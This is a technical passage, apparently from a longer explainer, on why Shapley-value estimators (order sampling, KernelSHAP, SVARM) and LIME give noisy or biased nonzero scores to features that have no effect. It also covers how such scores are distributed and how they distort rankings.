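$I$ is how much the joint effect of features 1 and 2 differs from the sum of their separate effects. Fitting the sample {1}, {2} and {1, 3} gives $\phi_3 = I/2$. For each of the other samples, the score of feature 3 is the number in the table above times $I$, so the standard deviation of the score is $0.27\,|I|$. The separate effects of features 1 and 2 do not affect the score.

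This error can be large for the exclusive-or function from the previous section. With the same input and background row, $I = 0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$. If we add an unused third feature, all three exact scores are zero. But the same three coalitions give scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the unused feature gets the −1.

In larger models, the fitted function leaves a residual for each coalition, which is the part of the coalition's value that adding up scores cannot reproduce. Over all coalitions, the weighted residuals balance, so moving credit from one feature to another would only increase the error. In a random sample these residuals usually don't balance, and the fit shifts credit between features to reduce the error on the sampled coalitions. Nothing in the equations identifies a feature as unused, so an unused feature can receive some of that credit. The residuals act like measurement errors in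 an ordinary regression, even when the software has computed every $v(S)$ exactly.

Without interactions, there are no residuals. Suppose that the value function is additive:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The scores $\phi_i = c_i$ then fit every coalition perfectly, so they are the solution whenever the sample determines a unique one. An unused feature has $c_i = 0$ and therefore scores exactly zero.

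For example, Främling's linear function with an ignored third feature added has an average output of 0.5, and its exact scores at the input (0.7, 0.8) are 0.06, 0.21 and 0. The coalitions {1} and {2} have values of 0.56 and 0.71. They are enough to determine all three scores, because they fix the first two and the three must add up to 0.27, so the third is 0. The coalitions {1} and {2, 3} are not enough, since both only show that $\phi_1$ is 0.06. The other two scores could be any two numbers that add up to 0.21, and the result depends on how the software's solver handles such cases. In general, KernelSHAP needs at least $n - 1$ coalitions with independent equations to determine the scores of $n$ features.

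The value function must also stay fixed while the software evaluates the coalitions. If the software draws new background rows for each coalition, the estimated values contain random errors that no set of scores can fit. Suppose these errors make $v(\{1\})$ too high by 0.03 and $v(\{2\})$ too low by 0.01. The first two scores become 0.09 and 0.20, and the third has to be −0.02. A fixed background set prevents this, although the average over that set can still be inaccurate.

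With a fixed background set, KernelSHAP also gives a linear model's feature a score of exactly zero when the feature is at its reference value, because its $c_i$ is zero. With the whole grid as background data, KernelSHAP would therefore score both of Främling's features zero at (0.5, 0.5), where iml gave nonzero scores. But KernelSHAP may give an unused feature a nonzero score if other features interact, while the order sampler in iml always scores unused features zero.

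The KernelSHAP code in the SHAP repository also offers an L1 penalty, as Covert and Lee mention. The penalty grows with the absolute size of each score and tends to set small scores to exactly zero. It can remove a spurious score from an unused feature, but it can also remove a small real one. Chen and colleagues describe the regularised version as having less variance but some bias.

### An unbiased version with more noise

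In the three-feature example, the scores average to the exact ones over all 20 samples. Covert and Lee could not prove that this holds for KernelSHAP in general. KernelSHAP computes its scores using the inverse of a matrix that records how often each feature, and each pair of features, appears in the sampled coalitions. The values this inverse multiplies depend on the same random sample, so the average of the result is hard to work out. Covert and Lee did prove that the scores converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows. When they explained one prediction of an income model 250 times, almost all the error was variance rather than bias.

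Covert and Lee also derived a version that is provably unbiased. It replaces the sampled matrix with its expected value, which depends only on the number of features. For three features, the score of feature 3 then becomes

$$\hat\phi_3 = \frac{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}{3} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a(S_m)\,v(S_m)$$

where the multiplier $a$ is 2 for {3}, 1 for {1, 3} and {2, 3}, −1 for {1} and {2}, and −2 for {1, 2}.

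For the 20 samples above, this formula gives feature 3, the unused feature, a score of −1/3 if the sample contains {1, 2} and +1/3 if it does not. Each score occurs in 10 samples, so feature 3 never gets a zero. The standard deviation of its scores is 0.33, compared with 0.27 for ordinary KernelSHAP.

The unbiased version can also give an unused feature a nonzero score when the function is additive. For the linear function at (0.7, 0.8), the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 3} give the unused feature a score of −0.147, whereas ordinary KernelSHAP gives it zero. This is a plausible reason why Covert and Lee also found that ordinary KernelSHAP has much lower variance on real data. Once the fit is determined, ordinary KernelSHAP exactly reproduces the additive part of the value function, so only the interactions contribute noise. In the unbiased version, the additive part contributes noise as well.

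### Subtracting two separate averages

In the formula for $\hat\phi_3$, coalitions that contain feature 3 have positive multipliers and coalitions without it have negative ones. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, build their estimators on a simpler subtraction of this kind. They split the Shapley formula into two averages:

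$$\phi_i = \underbrace{\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\, v(S \cup \{i\})}_{\phi_i^+} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\, v(S)}_{\phi_i^-}$$

The weights $w_S$ come from the Shapley formula. The first average covers coalitions with feature $i$, and the second covers coalitions without it. If we calculate both in full, the result is the same as before, but it changes when we estimate them from different random coalitions.

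Their basic algorithm, SVARM, alternates between two kinds of random coalition. It adds the value of the first to the running average $\hat\phi_i^+$ of every feature in that coalition. It adds the value of the second to the running average $\hat\phi_i^-$ of every feature missing from that one. The estimates are unbiased, and because the two averages use independent coalitions, their variances add up:

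$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{(\sigma_i^+)^2}{m_i^+} + \frac{(\sigma_i^-)^2}{m_i^-}$$

Here $m_i^+$ and $m_i^-$ are the numbers of values in the two averages, and $\sigma_i^+$ and $\sigma_i^-$ are the standard deviations of the coalition values with and without the feature.

For an unused feature, adding it to a coalition changes nothing, so both standard deviations equal the same $\sigma_i$ and

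$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \sigma_i^2\left(\frac{1}{m_i^+} + \frac{1}{m_i^-}\right)$$

An unused feature gets a noisy KernelSHAP score with any finite number of samples, unless every coalition has the same value, in which case there is nothing to explain.

In the three-feature example, a randomly chosen coalition without feature 3 has a value of 1 with probability 1/3, so $\sigma_3^2$ is 2/9. The table compares the standard errors for 100 paired differences with those for two averages of 100 values each. Both use 200 coalition values per feature.

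| Feature | Exact score | Standard error, paired differences | Standard error, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 (unused) | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |

The unused feature's score goes from having no noise to having the most. Using separate averages adds no noise to feature 1's score here, because every coalition without feature 1 has a value of 0, so the second average is always exact.

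Additive functions also produce this noise. For the linear function at (0.7, 0.8), the standard errors with two averages of 100 values are 0.015 for $x_1$, 0.004 for $x_2$ and 0.017 for the unused feature. A feature's own effect is the same in every coalition of its first average and absent from the second, so all the noise in its score comes from the other features. The score of $x_2$ has the smallest error because its noise comes only from $x_1$, which has a small effect. The unused feature has the largest error because it gets noise from both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

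### What reusing the evaluations gains

Kolpaczki and colleagues accept this noise because separate averages make better use of each evaluation. A paired difference needs two coalition values and, on its own, updates one feature's score. Scoring all features on a shared order takes fewer evaluations per feature, but still about $n$ to give each feature one marginal contribution. SVARM can use a single coalition value to update the averages of many features.

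With 14 features, SVARM first spends 28 evaluations to put one value into each average. After 1,000 more, each average has gained about 154 values. If each of the 28 averages had needed its own evaluations, it would have gained only 36. Going through random orders would give each feature about 71 marginal contributions for the same cost. The advantage grows with the number of features. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that

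$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) \le \frac{2H_n}{T - 2n}\left((\sigma_i^+)^2 + (\sigma_i^-)^2\right)$$

where $T$ is the total number of evaluations and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, which grows only logarithmically. The corresponding bound for random orders grows in proportion to $n$.

Having more values can outweigh the loss of pairing when a feature's marginal contributions vary a lot between coalitions, but never when the model doesn't use the feature.

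KernelSHAP also reuses evaluations. Olsen and Jullum point out that every coalition value helps determine every score, and they think this is why KernelSHAP is more efficient than sampling orders. But reuse makes the method less flexible. Chen and colleagues note that a related estimator can't use more draws for the features that vary most, because it scores all features together.

Stratified SVARM, a second algorithm by Kolpaczki and colleagues, removes part of the noise. It keeps separate averages for each coalition size and combines them at the end, so every evaluated coalition updates the scores of all features. The noise in an unused feature's score then comes only from differences between coalitions of the same size, which tend to be smaller than those between coalitions in general.

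Kolpaczki and colleagues compared Stratified SVARM with KernelSHAP and other methods on a sentiment model for 14-word film reviews, a classifier of images divided into 14 patches, and an income model. A variant of Stratified SVARM that never draws the same coalition twice came close to KernelSHAP, and both were well ahead of the other methods. Olsen and Jullum are less favourable, judging the results for explaining predictions to be similar to or worse than those of a basic version of KernelSHAP. Both KernelSHAP and the Stratified SVARM variant can give unused features nonzero scores, but the experiments do not show how large these were, because Kolpaczki and colleagues averaged the squared error over all features.

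## What makes LIME's scores vary around zero, or miss it?

LIME, like KernelSHAP, fits a linear function to a random sample of model outputs, so its scores also change from run to run. With the default settings for numerical data, LIME also replaces each feature's value with the range it falls in, so the score of a feature at its average value often converges to a nonzero number. A larger sample reduces the run-to-run noise but not this error.

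### How tabular LIME computes a score

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default Python version for numerical data. The software first divides each feature's range into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training rows. To explain an input $x$, it then goes through six steps:

1. Make 5,000 perturbed copies. For each feature separately, pick one of the four bins at random and draw a value inside it, from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
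2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of $e^{-k/(2\nu^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of features whose bin differs from that of $x$. The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how fast the weights fall, and its default is $\sqrt{0.75n}$ for $n$ features.
4. Replace every value in every copy with 1 if it lies in the same bin as the value in $x$, and with 0 otherwise.
5. Optionally, keep only the features that seem to matter most.
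6. Fit the outputs to these ones and zeros by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

The penalty pulls scores towards zero, but at its default size of 1 it has a negligible effect with 5,000 copies. When Garreau and von Luxburg raised the penalty to 1,000, the scores clearly shrank.

The fourth step discards information. We can see this with Främling's function again, $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, at the input (0.5, 0.5), with bin edges at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A value on an edge belongs to the lower bin, so both features are in the bin from 0.25 to 0.5. The copies (0.62, 0.31) and (0.95, 0.48) both become (0, 1), so the surrogate has to predict the same number for both, even though their outputs are 0.403 and 0.621.

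The scores vary because the surrogate cannot reproduce part of the model's outputs, and each run draws a different sample of the resulting errors. The model adds no noise, since it always returns the same output for the same copy.

### How noisy is an unused feature's score?

LIME draws each feature independently, so whether an unused feature lands in the right bin has nothing to do with the output. Its coefficient is roughly the average misfit of the copies in the same bin as $x$, minus the average misfit of the other copies. These two averages are rarely equal in a finite sample. With $M$ copies, the variance of the coefficient is approximately

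$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{\sigma_r^2}{M\,\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the misfit and $z_j$ is the column of ones and zeros for feature $j$. With four equally likely bins, $z_j$ is 1 a quarter of the time and its variance is 3/16.

The formula assumes a large sample, a negligible penalty, no selection step and nearly equal weights. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of copies, but only by about 5% with two features and the default bandwidth. A much smaller bandwidth would concentrate the weight on a few copies and make the scores noisier.

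Suppose we add a feature that Främling's function ignores. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.220. At (0.5, 0.5), the surrogate explains so little of this variation that the misfit still has a standard deviation of 0.213. With 5,000 copies, the standard error of the unused feature's score is then about 0.007. The order sampler in iml would give this feature exactly zero, and so would KernelSHAP with a fixed background set, because the function has no interactions. Because LIME bins the feature values, its surrogate can't fit even a linear model exactly.

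If we turned off binning and fitted the raw values, the surrogate could reproduce a linear model exactly, and almost all of this noise would disappear. For other models, some misfit usually remains. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero in a simplified version of tabular LIME.

For images, LIME divides the picture into patches, without using bins, and hides each patch with probability 1/2, by default filling it with its average colour (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024, *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*). The list of hidden patches completely determines the perturbed image, so misfit arises only when the patches' effects aren't additive, which is also the source of KernelSHAP's noise.

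Another problem with image LIME is that when there are many patches, the sample contains hardly any images close to the original. With 200 patches, nearly every perturbed image hides between 40% and 60% of them. For a photograph of a hyena, Rashid and colleagues found that the model's outputs varied less as they increased the number of patches from 50 to 200, and the scores became small and almost uniform. A patch can therefore score near zero because LIME barely tested it, even though the model needs it to recognise the animal.

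### The score that LIME settles on

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for any bounded model, the scores approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. If the bandwidth is large enough for all copies to count about equally, the value for feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{same bin as } x_j] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{another bin}]$$

In words, it is the average output of the copies that share the bin of $x_j$, minus the average output of the rest.

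The proof gives a sample size that guarantees a given accuracy, but this bound is far too conservative to be useful. For two features, four bins and outputs between −1 and 1, it requires about $4 \times 10^{17}$ copies to keep the error below 0.01 with 95% probability. In practice, scores from runs with 5,000 copies clustered closely around the predicted values.

For an unused feature, the two averages are equal and the limit is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the limit is also zero for smaller bandwidths. They tested this on a model of wine quality that ignored the last six features, and the scores of those features scattered around zero over 100 runs. LIME's error for an unused feature is therefore sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows.

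A feature at its reference value is different. For a linear model, the limit is

$$\beta_j = w_j\left(m_{\text{own}} - m_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where $m_{\text{own}}$ is the average value in the bin of $x_j$ and $m_{\text{others}}$ is the mean of the other bins' averages. The exact value of $x_j$ does not appear. In Främling's example, LIME gives an input of 0.26 the same expected score as 0.5, although their Shapley values differ.

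For an evenly spread feature, the four bins have averages of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. At 0.5, the difference between the bin's average and that of the other three is 0.375 − 0.542, or −0.167, which gives scores of −0.050 for $x_1$ and −0.117 for $x_2$. At 0.51, both features are in the next bin and both scores change sign. None of the four bins is centred on the feature's average of 0.5, so the scores don't converge to zero as the software draws more copies.

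With an odd number of bins, a feature's value can fall in the middle bin and get a score near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a ten-feature linear model's output for the same input, first with four bins and then with five. With five, all the scores dropped to nearly zero, whatever the features' weights. They consider this a flaw because changing the number of bins should not make important features look irrelevant. Five bins would give $x_2$ a score of zero at 0.5, which matches its Shapley value, but also at 0.41, where its Shapley value is −0.063.

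Narrower bins bring the limit closer to zero at the average. With ten bins, the expected scores at (0.5, 0.5) would be −0.017 and −0.039, about a third of their values with four bins. But only a tenth of the copies would then share a feature's bin, so the standard error would be roughly 1.4 times as large.

The averages in the formula also cover the whole range of the data, even when the explanation is meant to be local. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ when it is positive. They argue that $x_3$ and $x_4$ should score zero for an input with a negative $x_6$. Both LIME and exact Shapley values can give them nonzero scores, because both methods also evaluate inputs with a positive $x_6$. These scores do not contradict the result for unused features, because $x_3$ and $x_4$ do not count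 as unused here if the model uses them for other inputs.

### What happens when researchers repeat the run

Zhang, Song and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. In each region, only three features determined the label. They then trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on each of six points, one per region, and recorded the three features it selected each time.

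Different runs selected different features for the same point. LIME also tended to select the first three features, which define the regions, over the features that mattered within a region. For one point, Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the perturbed copies to a tenth of its original value, and LIME then selected the three local features. Using more copies with the original spread would not have corrected the preference for the first three features, because it came from the settings.

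These counts show how often a feature made the top three, but not its score or sign. The selection step can make a little noise look like a large disagreement, because two features with almost equal scores may swap places from run to run. It can also hide noise by leaving an unused feature out of the chart. An unused feature that does get in probably had an unusually large score by chance in that run.

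Some explanations were stable. For one of two newsgroup posts, LIME chose the same three words in every run. On a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, it chose the same five features in nearly all 50 runs.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, lists variation between repeated runs among LIME's known stability problems, and *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same score each time, but that score contains as much error as the score from any other single run.

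On the other hand, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports very consistent LIME scores over ten seeds for a model that detects faults in energy systems. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares surrogates on tabular data and finds the linear ones "highly stable but overly simplistic", while more flexible surrogates vary more between runs.

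Neither result is very informative about scores near zero. The energy study divides the distance between each run's scores and their mean by the size of the whole set of mean scores. If one feature scores 0.5 and an unused one switches between 0.01 and −0.01, the explanation still counts as about 98% stable. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how similarly two runs rank the regions of an image. This measure has the opposite weakness, because regions with no effect change places at random and lower the agreement even when their scores are tiny.

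### Främling's LIME scores

At (0.5, 0.5), Främling got LIME scores of −0.054 for $x_1$ and −0.097 for $x_2$. He attributed them to sampling, as he did the deviations in the Shapley values. Both are close to the −0.050 and −0.117 that four bins would produce without sampling noise.

He used version 0.5.1 of the R package lime with default parameters. R Documentation's *Create a model explanation function based on training data* lists four quantile bins as the default, and the package manual on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, lists 5,000 perturbed copies. According to the package's *Releases* page on GitHub, the software switches to standard bins when quantile bins are not feasible. On an evenly spaced grid, equal-width bins would have the same edges as quantile bins.

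His other results also point to four bins. LIME's "explanation fit" is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. He was puzzled that it was only 0.06 at (0.5, 0.5) but 0.5 at (0.7, 0.8). With four equally likely bins and equal weights, it should be 0.0625 at the first input and 0.485 at the second. A surrogate without bins would have fitted this linear function almost perfectly at both inputs, with coefficients near 0.3 and 0.7.

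The formula can be refined for the R package. By default, the package weights copies by Gower distance, which is the average difference between two rows after dividing each feature's difference by its range. The lowest bin also holds 6 of the grid's 21 values, while the others hold 5 each. The last column of the table assumes that the package draws bins in these proportions, spreads values evenly within each bin and weights every copy by one minus its Gower distance from the input.

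| Input | Feature | Exact Shapley value | LIME score published by Främling | Expected with four equal bins | Expected with the R package's weights and bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | $x_1$ | 0 | −0.054 | −0.050 | −0.043 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | $x_2$ | 0 | −0.097 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | $x_1$ | 0.06 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | $x_2$ | 0.21 | 0.331 | 0.350 | 0.330 |

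With 5,000 copies, the standard errors of these scores are roughly 0.004 to 0.007. All four published scores are within two standard errors of the last column, but at (0.5, 0.5) the score of $x_2$ is more than ten standard errors from zero, too far for sampling noise to explain. If the score should be zero, these two scores are mostly bias, and repeated runs would vary around −0.04 and −0.10.

The 2023 paper complicates matters. There Främling ran LIME 50 times on his linear function of four features, again with every feature at 0.5, and the averages were close to zero. He also explained a prediction for a nonlinear function:

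$$0.7\,h(x_1) + 0.3\,h(x_2) + x_3^2 + x_4^2\,(2x_4^2 - 1.5), \qquad h(t) = t\sin(10t)$$

Each term depends on a single feature, so the limit is again the term's average in the feature's own bin minus its average in the other bins.

| Function | Feature | Expected with four equal bins | LIME average over 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_1 = 0.5$ | −0.067 | −0.003 |
| Linear | $x_2 = 0.5$ | −0.050 | 0.001 |
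| Linear | $x_3 = 0.5$ | −0.033 | 0.001 |
| Linear | $x_4 = 0.5$ | −0.017 | −0.002 |
| Nonlinear | $x_1 = 0.63$ | −0.047 | −0.049 |
| Nonlinear | $x_2 = 0.63$ | −0.020 | −0.021 |
| Nonlinear | $x_3 = 0.59$ | 0.083 | 0.095 |
| Nonlinear | $x_4 = 0.81$ | 0.219 | 0.216 |

The nonlinear results match four bins well, given that LIME was explaining a trained model that only approximated the function. The linear results do not match at all. Even with only 100 copies per run, the average for $x_1$ would have a standard error of about 0.005, so noise could not have hidden a shift of −0.067.

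One possible reason is that 0.5 lies exactly on a bin edge. If the software placed it in the lower bin in about half the runs and the upper bin in the rest, shifts of −0.067 and +0.067 would cancel in the average, and single runs would vary widely. The paper reports large variance and random sign changes for this input, but it does not say how the runs treated the edge. Using five bins would also remove the shift, but Främling says he used default parameters unless stated otherwise, and he mentions no such change.

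In the nonlinear example, LIME and Shapley values can differ a lot for a feature near its reference value. At $x_4 = 0.81$, the feature's term is only about 0.02 below its average, and the Shapley scores averaged −0.040. LIME gave the same feature 0.216, the largest score of the four, because the term is much higher on average between 0.75 and 1 than elsewhere.

For the person from the Adult income data set, the Shapley scores for race and weekly working hours both averaged 0.000, but the LIME scores differed. Race averaged −0.001, as expected for a feature the model apparently never uses, while working hours averaged −0.075.

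Features whose effects cancel have a similar problem. In the earlier example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with the input (1, −1), the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero. LIME with equal weights multiplies the difference between bins for $x_1$ by the average of $x_2$, which is 1. If the value 1 lies in the top bin of $x_1$, the score converges to a positive number.

The table compares the four methods for features whose exact Shapley value is zero. In this comparison, absent features take values from the background data, KernelSHAP uses a fixed background set but only some of the coalitions, and LIME uses its default bins without a selection step.

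| Method | Unused feature | Feature at its reference value | Cancelling feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order sampling with paired evaluation | Exactly zero | Noisy around zero; exactly zero if the background is one row with the same value | Noisy around zero |
| Separate averages | Noisy around zero | Noisy around zero | Noisy around zero |
| KernelSHAP | Exactly zero if the model has no interactions, otherwise noisy around zero | Exactly zero if the model has no interactions, otherwise noisy around zero | Noisy around zero |
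| Tabular LIME | Noisy around zero | Usually noisy around a different target | Usually noisy around a different target |

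## Are the spurious scores normally distributed?

Averages of many independent random draws tend to follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Främling claimed that the spurious scores are "normally distributed around zero" but did not test this. The claim fits his Shapley example very well but fails for some other features with no effect. Even where it holds, the noise can mislead anyone who averages absolute scores or reads only the longest bar on a chart.

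### The central limit theorem

Order sampling averages $M$ independent differences. Each of them has the exact score $\phi_j$ as its mean and some standard deviation $\sigma_j$. According to the central limit theorem, if $\sigma_j$ is finite and greater than zero,

$$\frac{\hat\phi_j - \phi_j}{\sigma_j/\sqrt{M}} \;\longrightarrow\; N(0, 1) \qquad \text{as } M \to \infty$$

The error divided by the standard error approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the distribution of a single difference. A finite background data set has only finitely many combinations of order and row, so $\sigma_j$ is finite.

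For $x_2$ in Främling's linear function at (0.5, 0.5), a single difference is equally likely to be any of 21 values between −0.35 and 0.35. This distribution is flat, but it is symmetric and has no extreme values, so an average of 100 draws is almost exactly normal. The standard error is 0.021, so the score for $x_2$ should fall between −0.021 and 0.021 in about 68% of runs, and between −0.042 and 0.042 in about 95%.

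*Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro et al., 2009) used the theorem to put a confidence interval around a sampled Shapley value. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% interval for explanations, $\hat\phi_j \pm 1.96\,\sigma_j/\sqrt{M}$.

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that the central limit theorem only describes what happens as the number of draws approaches infinity. With a finite number of draws from an unknown distribution, we don't know how far the distribution of the average is from normal, so the confidence interval's coverage isn't guaranteed. They instead propose bounds that hold for any number of draws.

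The Berry–Esseen theorem does limit the discrepancy. The probability that a score falls below any given value differs from the normal probability by at most about

$$\frac{0.47\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta_j - \phi_j|^3}{\sigma_j^3\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is a single difference. Maleki and colleagues point out that this is no help to someone who doesn't know the distribution. In Främling's example we do know it, and the limit is 0.06 for 100 draws. In the exclusive-or example, where each draw is +1 or −1, the limit is 0.047 and the largest actual discrepancy is about 0.04, because the score moves in steps of 0.02 and lands exactly on zero in 8% of runs.

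### Rare large contributions

The objection matters most when a few draws are much larger than the rest. Suppose a fraud model adds 1 to its output for a feature value found in one background row in a thousand, and adds nothing for the values in the other rows. It adds 0.001 for the input's value. The average over the background is also 0.001, so the exact score is zero. Each sampled difference is then +0.001 with probability 0.999 and −0.999 with probability 0.001.

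In 90% of runs with 100 draws, the rare row never comes up and the score is 0.001. In most of the other runs, it comes up once and the score is −0.009. The errors average to zero over many runs, even though most scores are positive.

The confidence interval fails too. When the rare row is missing, all 100 differences are identical, so their variance is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0.001. The nominal 95% interval contains the exact score in fewer than 10% of runs. The Berry–Esseen bound is about 1.5 here, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. With 10,000 draws, the rare row comes up about ten times per run, and the normal distribution becomes a reasonable approximation.

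A variance of zero in a package's output is therefore not proof that the model ignores a feature.

### Regression coefficients

KernelSHAP's scores are not simple averages, but they are a smooth function of averages over the sampled coalitions, so a version of the theorem still applies. Covert and Lee showed this for their unbiased version and found the original too difficult to analyse. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, proved it for the original as well. For a large sample, the covariance matrix of the scores is approximately

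$$\frac{1}{M}\,\mathcal{J}^{-1}\,\mathcal{I}\,\mathcal{J}^{-1}$$

$\mathcal{J}$ depends only on how often features appear, individually and together, in random coalitions. $\mathcal{I}$ also includes the squared residuals of the fit to all coalitions.

Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a value function with four features. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536 coalitions, and the standard deviations matched the formula closely even at 256. Covert and Lee had left open whether KernelSHAP is unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich showed that it cannot be called unbiased, because any finite sample might contain too few different coalitions to determine a unique set of scores. In their example, the bias was negligible.

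A LIME coefficient is roughly a difference between two averages, so its distribution also becomes approximately normal as the number of copies grows. The distribution is centered on the value the coefficient converges to, which is often not zero. If a feature value on a bin edge switched bins between runs, as may have happened in Främling's 2023 experiment, the scores would form two clusters, one on each side of zero.

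### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

The theorem requires a standard deviation above zero, but under paired evaluation an unused feature's standard deviation is zero. Främling's description therefore does not fit unused features, and race was probably one of them in his Adult data.

The scores of some features that the model does use also have no noise. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if features interact only in pairs, KernelSHAP returns the exact scores once it has evaluated enough sampled coalitions, each paired with its opposite, to determine a solution. In the earlier three-feature example, {1}, {2} and their opposites are enough. Order sampling needs only a single order and its reverse. Both results assume a fixed value function, so random background rows would reintroduce noise.

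Very small samples can produce only a few different scores. With three coalitions, the unused feature in that same example could get just five.

Feature selection produces yet another shape. LIME's optional selection step and KernelSHAP's L1 penalty both set many small scores to exactly zero, which leaves a tall spike at zero and some scores on either side. As a simplified case, suppose the software drops every score smaller than 1.5 standard errors. A feature with normal noise around zero then scores exactly zero in 87% of runs. In the remaining 13%, its score averages 1.9 standard errors in size, more than twice the average without selection. (An L1 penalty also shrinks the scores it keeps, so they would be smaller than this.)

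In 2023, Främling plotted the spread of the scores over 50 runs for four models, but did not test whether they were normally distributed. Mayer and Wüthrich compared standard deviations, not the shapes of the distributions. Fifty runs would be enough to reveal two separate clusters or a large spike at zero, but not a slight departure from normality.

### Averaging absolute scores

If the noise is symmetric around zero, the sign of a zero-effect feature's score is a coin toss, and two runs disagree about it half the time. The size of the score is more predictable. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is

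$$\mathbb{E}|\hat\phi_j| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\mathrm{SE} \approx 0.80\;\mathrm{SE}$$

The score for $x_2$ in Främling's example has a standard error of 0.021, so its expected absolute value is 0.017. Over many runs, the average of the signed scores would approach zero, but the average of their absolute values would approach 0.017.

This affects global rankings, which often use the mean absolute score over many inputs. Adding more inputs makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the inflation, whereas using four times as many draws per input halves it. For a fixed amount of computing, it can therefore be better to explain fewer inputs with more draws each.

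The inflation mainly affects scores near zero. If the exact score is one standard error from zero, the absolute value of the estimate averages 1.17 standard errors. At two standard errors it averages 2.02, and at three the difference is negligible.

Unequal noise can make an unused feature rank above one that affects the model's output. Suppose one feature has an exact score of 0.010 or −0.010 for every input, with a standard error of 0.002, while an unused feature has a standard error of 0.021 because the estimator does not use paired evaluation. As more inputs are explained, their mean absolute scores approach 0.010 and 0.017, so the unused feature becomes more certain to rank higher.

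Paired evaluation prevents this mistake, since an unused feature then averages exactly zero. In a linear model it also preserves the ranking when the features have the same distribution. Both the exact scores and their noise are proportional to the weight, so the noise raises every feature's average by the same factor. On Främling's grid with 100 draws, the increase is less than 1%. His 2023 results for the four-feature linear function agree with this. Scaled to add up to one, the mean absolute Shapley scores averaged 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the same as the weights.

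Squared scores are easier to correct. The expected value of $\hat\phi_j^2$ is $\phi_j^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2$, so subtracting an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{SE}^2$ removes the inflation on average. The absolute value has no equally simple correction because it has a sharp corner at zero.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, also have to deal with the corner of $|\phi|$ at zero. Their errors come from estimating the relationship between features and outcome from limited data, not from drawing coalitions. They replace $|\phi|$ with a smooth curve, $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, and increase $\beta$ with the amount of data so that the curve approaches $|\phi|$. Under their assumptions, the resulting estimate of the mean absolute score is asymptotically normal, except when the feature is irrelevant to the outcome,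 because the variance in their formula is then zero. They suggest setting a minimum variance, which keeps the confidence interval valid but makes it wider than necessary.

A feature that carries no information about the outcome can also get a high global score for a reason unrelated to sampling. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) examines uninformative features with many distinct values, which can get inflated SHAP scores in tree models. A tree can split on such a feature to fit chance patterns in its training data. The model then uses the feature, so a nonzero score correctly describes the model, and more draws would not remove it.

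### The largest of many noisy scores

People usually look first at the feature with the largest score, which is also where noise is most misleading. The largest spurious score tends to grow with the number of zero-effect features. The table assumes that all features have an exact score of zero and independent normal noise with a standard error of 0.021.

| Number of features | Median size of the largest score, in standard errors | Same, as a score | Chance that at least one score is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero |
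|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.014 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.038 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.70 | 0.057 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.39 | 0.071 | almost 100% |

Among 100 features with no effect, the highest score is typically four times what a single one would get. A threshold that works well for one feature chosen in advance is therefore too low for the highest-scoring feature.

### Errors that depend on each other

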